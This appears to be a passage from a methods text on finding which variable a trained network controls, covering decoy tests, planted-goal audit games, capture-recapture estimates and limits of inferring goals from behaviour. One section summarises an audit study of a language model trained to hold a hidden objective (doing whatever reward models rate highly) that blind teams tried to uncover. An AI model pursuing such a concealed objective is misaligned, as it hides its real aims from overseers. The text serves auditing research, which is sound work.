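The simplest way for a researcher to get test cars whose controlled variables she knows is to program them herself. For example, one car could hold a 20 m gap and another could keep its time to collision above 10 seconds. She then runs her full list of candidates and pushes on each car. If headway passes on the car that holds a gap, a pass for headway on the real network is weak evidence that it controls headway, and she needs different pushes. Marken's demonstration uses programmed fielders in this way for catching fly balls, and the fielder programmed to control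 velocity also keeps acceleration near zero.

Rothkopf and Hayhoe (2025), in *Computational elements of natural vision*, describe a simulated fielder that plans its run by optimal control, choosing the actions with the lowest expected cost. Its runs satisfy all the proposed rules for catching, although it represents none of the angles in them. A test that checks only whether those angles stay steady could therefore accept every rule.

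Decoys can give false comfort if they are too easy to reject or too few. If she tests 20 and none passes, the true pass rate for such decoys could still be as high as 14% (at 95% confidence). At that rate, 12 wrong candidates on her real list would produce one or two passes on average. She would need about 300 decoys without a pass to bring the limit down to 1%. A decoy can also be another form of the true variable. Someone who used "gap minus twice the speed" as a decoy for the driving network would see it pass and wrongly conclude that the test was unreliable. Decoys also cannot reveal a candidate that is missing from the list, however many she tests.

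### Networks with planted goals

The investigator can test whether her list tends to include the true variable by running the whole procedure on networks that a colleague has trained. The colleague could train ten driving networks, each with a reward written directly in terms of one quantity, such as a 25 m gap or a 3-second headway, and not tell her the quantities until she reports her findings. If she identifies eight of the ten, her true success rate could be anywhere from about 44% to 97%.

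Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, ran a game of this kind at Anthropic. They trained a language model to do whatever it believed preference models would rate highly, including things its training hadn't rewarded. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only send the model messages and didn't find it. One team is too few to separate the effect of limited access from the team's skill or luck, but the result is consistent with a narrower view of the model producing a poorer list of candidates. The teams searched training data, probed the model's behaviour and used sparse autoencoders, so the game tested how well people find an objective, not the disturbance procedure.

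The answer key for such a game can be wrong. The CoinRun network earned reward only for reaching the coin but learned to move right, so a colleague who had recorded "distance to the coin" as the answer would have marked a correct answer wrong. The colleague therefore has to verify each planted variable by disturbing it, ideally with different disturbances from the investigator's. This check relies partly on the same procedure the game is meant to test.

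Planted goals are probably also easier to find than natural ones. A colleague can plant only goals they can name, and somebody in the same field will probably name them too. If a network had come to control a combination of five readings with no familiar meaning, that combination would be much harder to identify, and a high score on planted headways and gaps is little evidence that it would be found. The colleague can reduce this problem by having a program draw formulas at random from the long list and training a network to hold each one steady.

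### Estimating what two sources missed

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking and releasing them, and counting the marked fish in a second catch. The investigator can treat two sources of candidates as the two catches. Suppose the reward formula and training situations suggest 12 candidates that deserve a test, the internal features suggest 10, and 4 are on both lists. The features found 4 of the first 12, or a third. If they found a third of all the worthwhile candidates, there must be

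$$\frac{12 \times 10}{4} = 30$$

She has seen $12 + 10 - 4 = 18$ of them, so about 12 remain unseen. The estimated total is sensitive to the overlap, and would be 40 with 3 shared candidates and 24 with 5.

The calculation assumes that a candidate on one list is no more likely than any other to be on the second. This is usually false, because some candidates are obvious to everybody. Suppose there are 100 worthwhile candidates, and each source has a 50% chance of suggesting each of 20 obvious ones but only a 2.5% chance for each of the 80 obscure ones. Each source will suggest about 12, with about 5 in common. The estimate is then about 29, less than a third of the true number. The estimate can also be too high. If the reward formula mostly yields quantities in the world and the features mostly yield internal quantities, for example, the lists will overlap too little.

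She also has to decide when two entries are the same candidate. Counting the two forms of headway as one candidate or two can change the overlap by one. Even a perfect estimate gives only the number of missing candidates, so it is most useful as a warning. An estimate of 12 unseen candidates, from sources that probably share biases, is a good reason to look for a third source before testing anything.

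### Does every experiment have this problem?

One could object that all experiments test hypotheses that somebody thought of. A trial that compares two drugs can't discover a third, but that doesn't make it worthless.

The comparison is fair if the investigator concludes only that the gap did better than own speed and acceleration, which is the kind of conclusion drawn from a drug trial. But "the network controls the gap" means that the gap is the one variable that explains the behaviour, and a comparison of three candidates doesn't support that. Rejections are better supported, because a candidate that clearly fails under a gentle push has failed regardless of which other candidates were tested.

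Another reply is that science corrects short lists over time. The fly-ball dispute supports this to some extent. The acceleration theory dates from 1968, and rival groups have kept adding candidates and finding targets that distinguish them, most recently in 2025. But each group had its own theory to defend and decades to do it. A company that examines a network before release may have one team, a few weeks, and nobody with an incentive to propose candidates the team left out. It could assign someone to propose them, or give two teams the same network and different sources of candidates.

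A program that writes out every formula relies less on imagination, but somebody still chose the quantities it combines. Gravity would probably not have been one of the 20 logged quantities in a fielding simulator, since a column with the same number in every row looks useless. To look for such omissions, the investigator can list the simulator's constants and vary each one. In a driving simulator, these include road friction, the car's mass and the delay between reading and action. If changing a constant changes the settled headway, that constant belongs in a formula.

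### How far behaviour alone can take us

An alternative to listing candidates is to record as much behaviour as possible and predict from that. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) worked out what an observer could conclude from behaviour. They assume that an agent acts as if it had a causal model of its surroundings and picks the decision with the highest expected utility according to that model. They also assume that the model correctly predicts the effects of the agent's decisions in the environment where the observer watched the agent. The observer sees situations, decisions and results, but not the model.

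In their example, a medical system chooses between two treatments. Two-fifths of patients have a certain blood pressure. Among these patients, treatment 1 restores everyone to health and treatment 0 restores half. The system is then used in a population where everyone takes another drug that sets their blood pressure to that level.

The records show treatment 1 ahead by 0.2, counted over all patients. For the remaining three-fifths, nobody has observed how either treatment works at that blood pressure, so the system might believe anything between complete success and complete failure for each. Its preference for treatment 1 therefore lies between $0.2 - 0.6 = -0.4$ and $0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8$. Bellot and colleagues give two models that agree on every record but disagree about which treatment is better for the new population.

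In a simple case like this, an observer can rule out a decision only if the visible difference exceeds the unseen share. With 90% of patients at the right blood pressure and treatment 1 ahead by 0.2, the preference would have been between 0.1 and 0.3, so the observer could be sure that the system wouldn't choose treatment 0. If the observer knows only that something about the patients has changed, no amount of earlier behaviour can rule out any decision.

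So far the observer knows what the system is trying to maximise, which our investigator does not. Bellot and colleagues also consider a system that pursues its own notion of health instead of the medical marker in the records. If the two agree in at least 90% of the cases where the marker indicates health, the range widens slightly, to between −0.64 and 0.82. If the observer assumes nothing about how they are related, the range covers every value from −1 to 1. A candidate is likewise an assumption about what the system pursues. It narrows the predictions for new situations, but around the wrong value if the candidate is wrong.

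Some descriptions of a system cannot be confirmed from its behaviour. Bellot and colleagues say that a system intends to be fair if, according to its own model, the outcome would have been equally good had the person belonged to another group. They prove that any behaviour is compatible with perfect fairness in this sense, and that behaviour can never show that a system is even close to it. An investigator with "treats both groups alike" on her list of candidates could instead test the difference in approval rates between the groups.

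These limits apply when an observer must predict a situation without trying it. Watching the system under several interventions tightens the bounds, and with a simulator the investigator can often run the new situation directly. The theorems also don't directly cover control loops, because they don't allow variables to affect each other in a circle. She would first have to unroll the loop, treating the gap at each moment as a separate variable that affects the next moment's acceleration. For a driving network, the limits matter most for roads and traffic that the simulator can't reproduce, where she can rely only on her chosen candidate.
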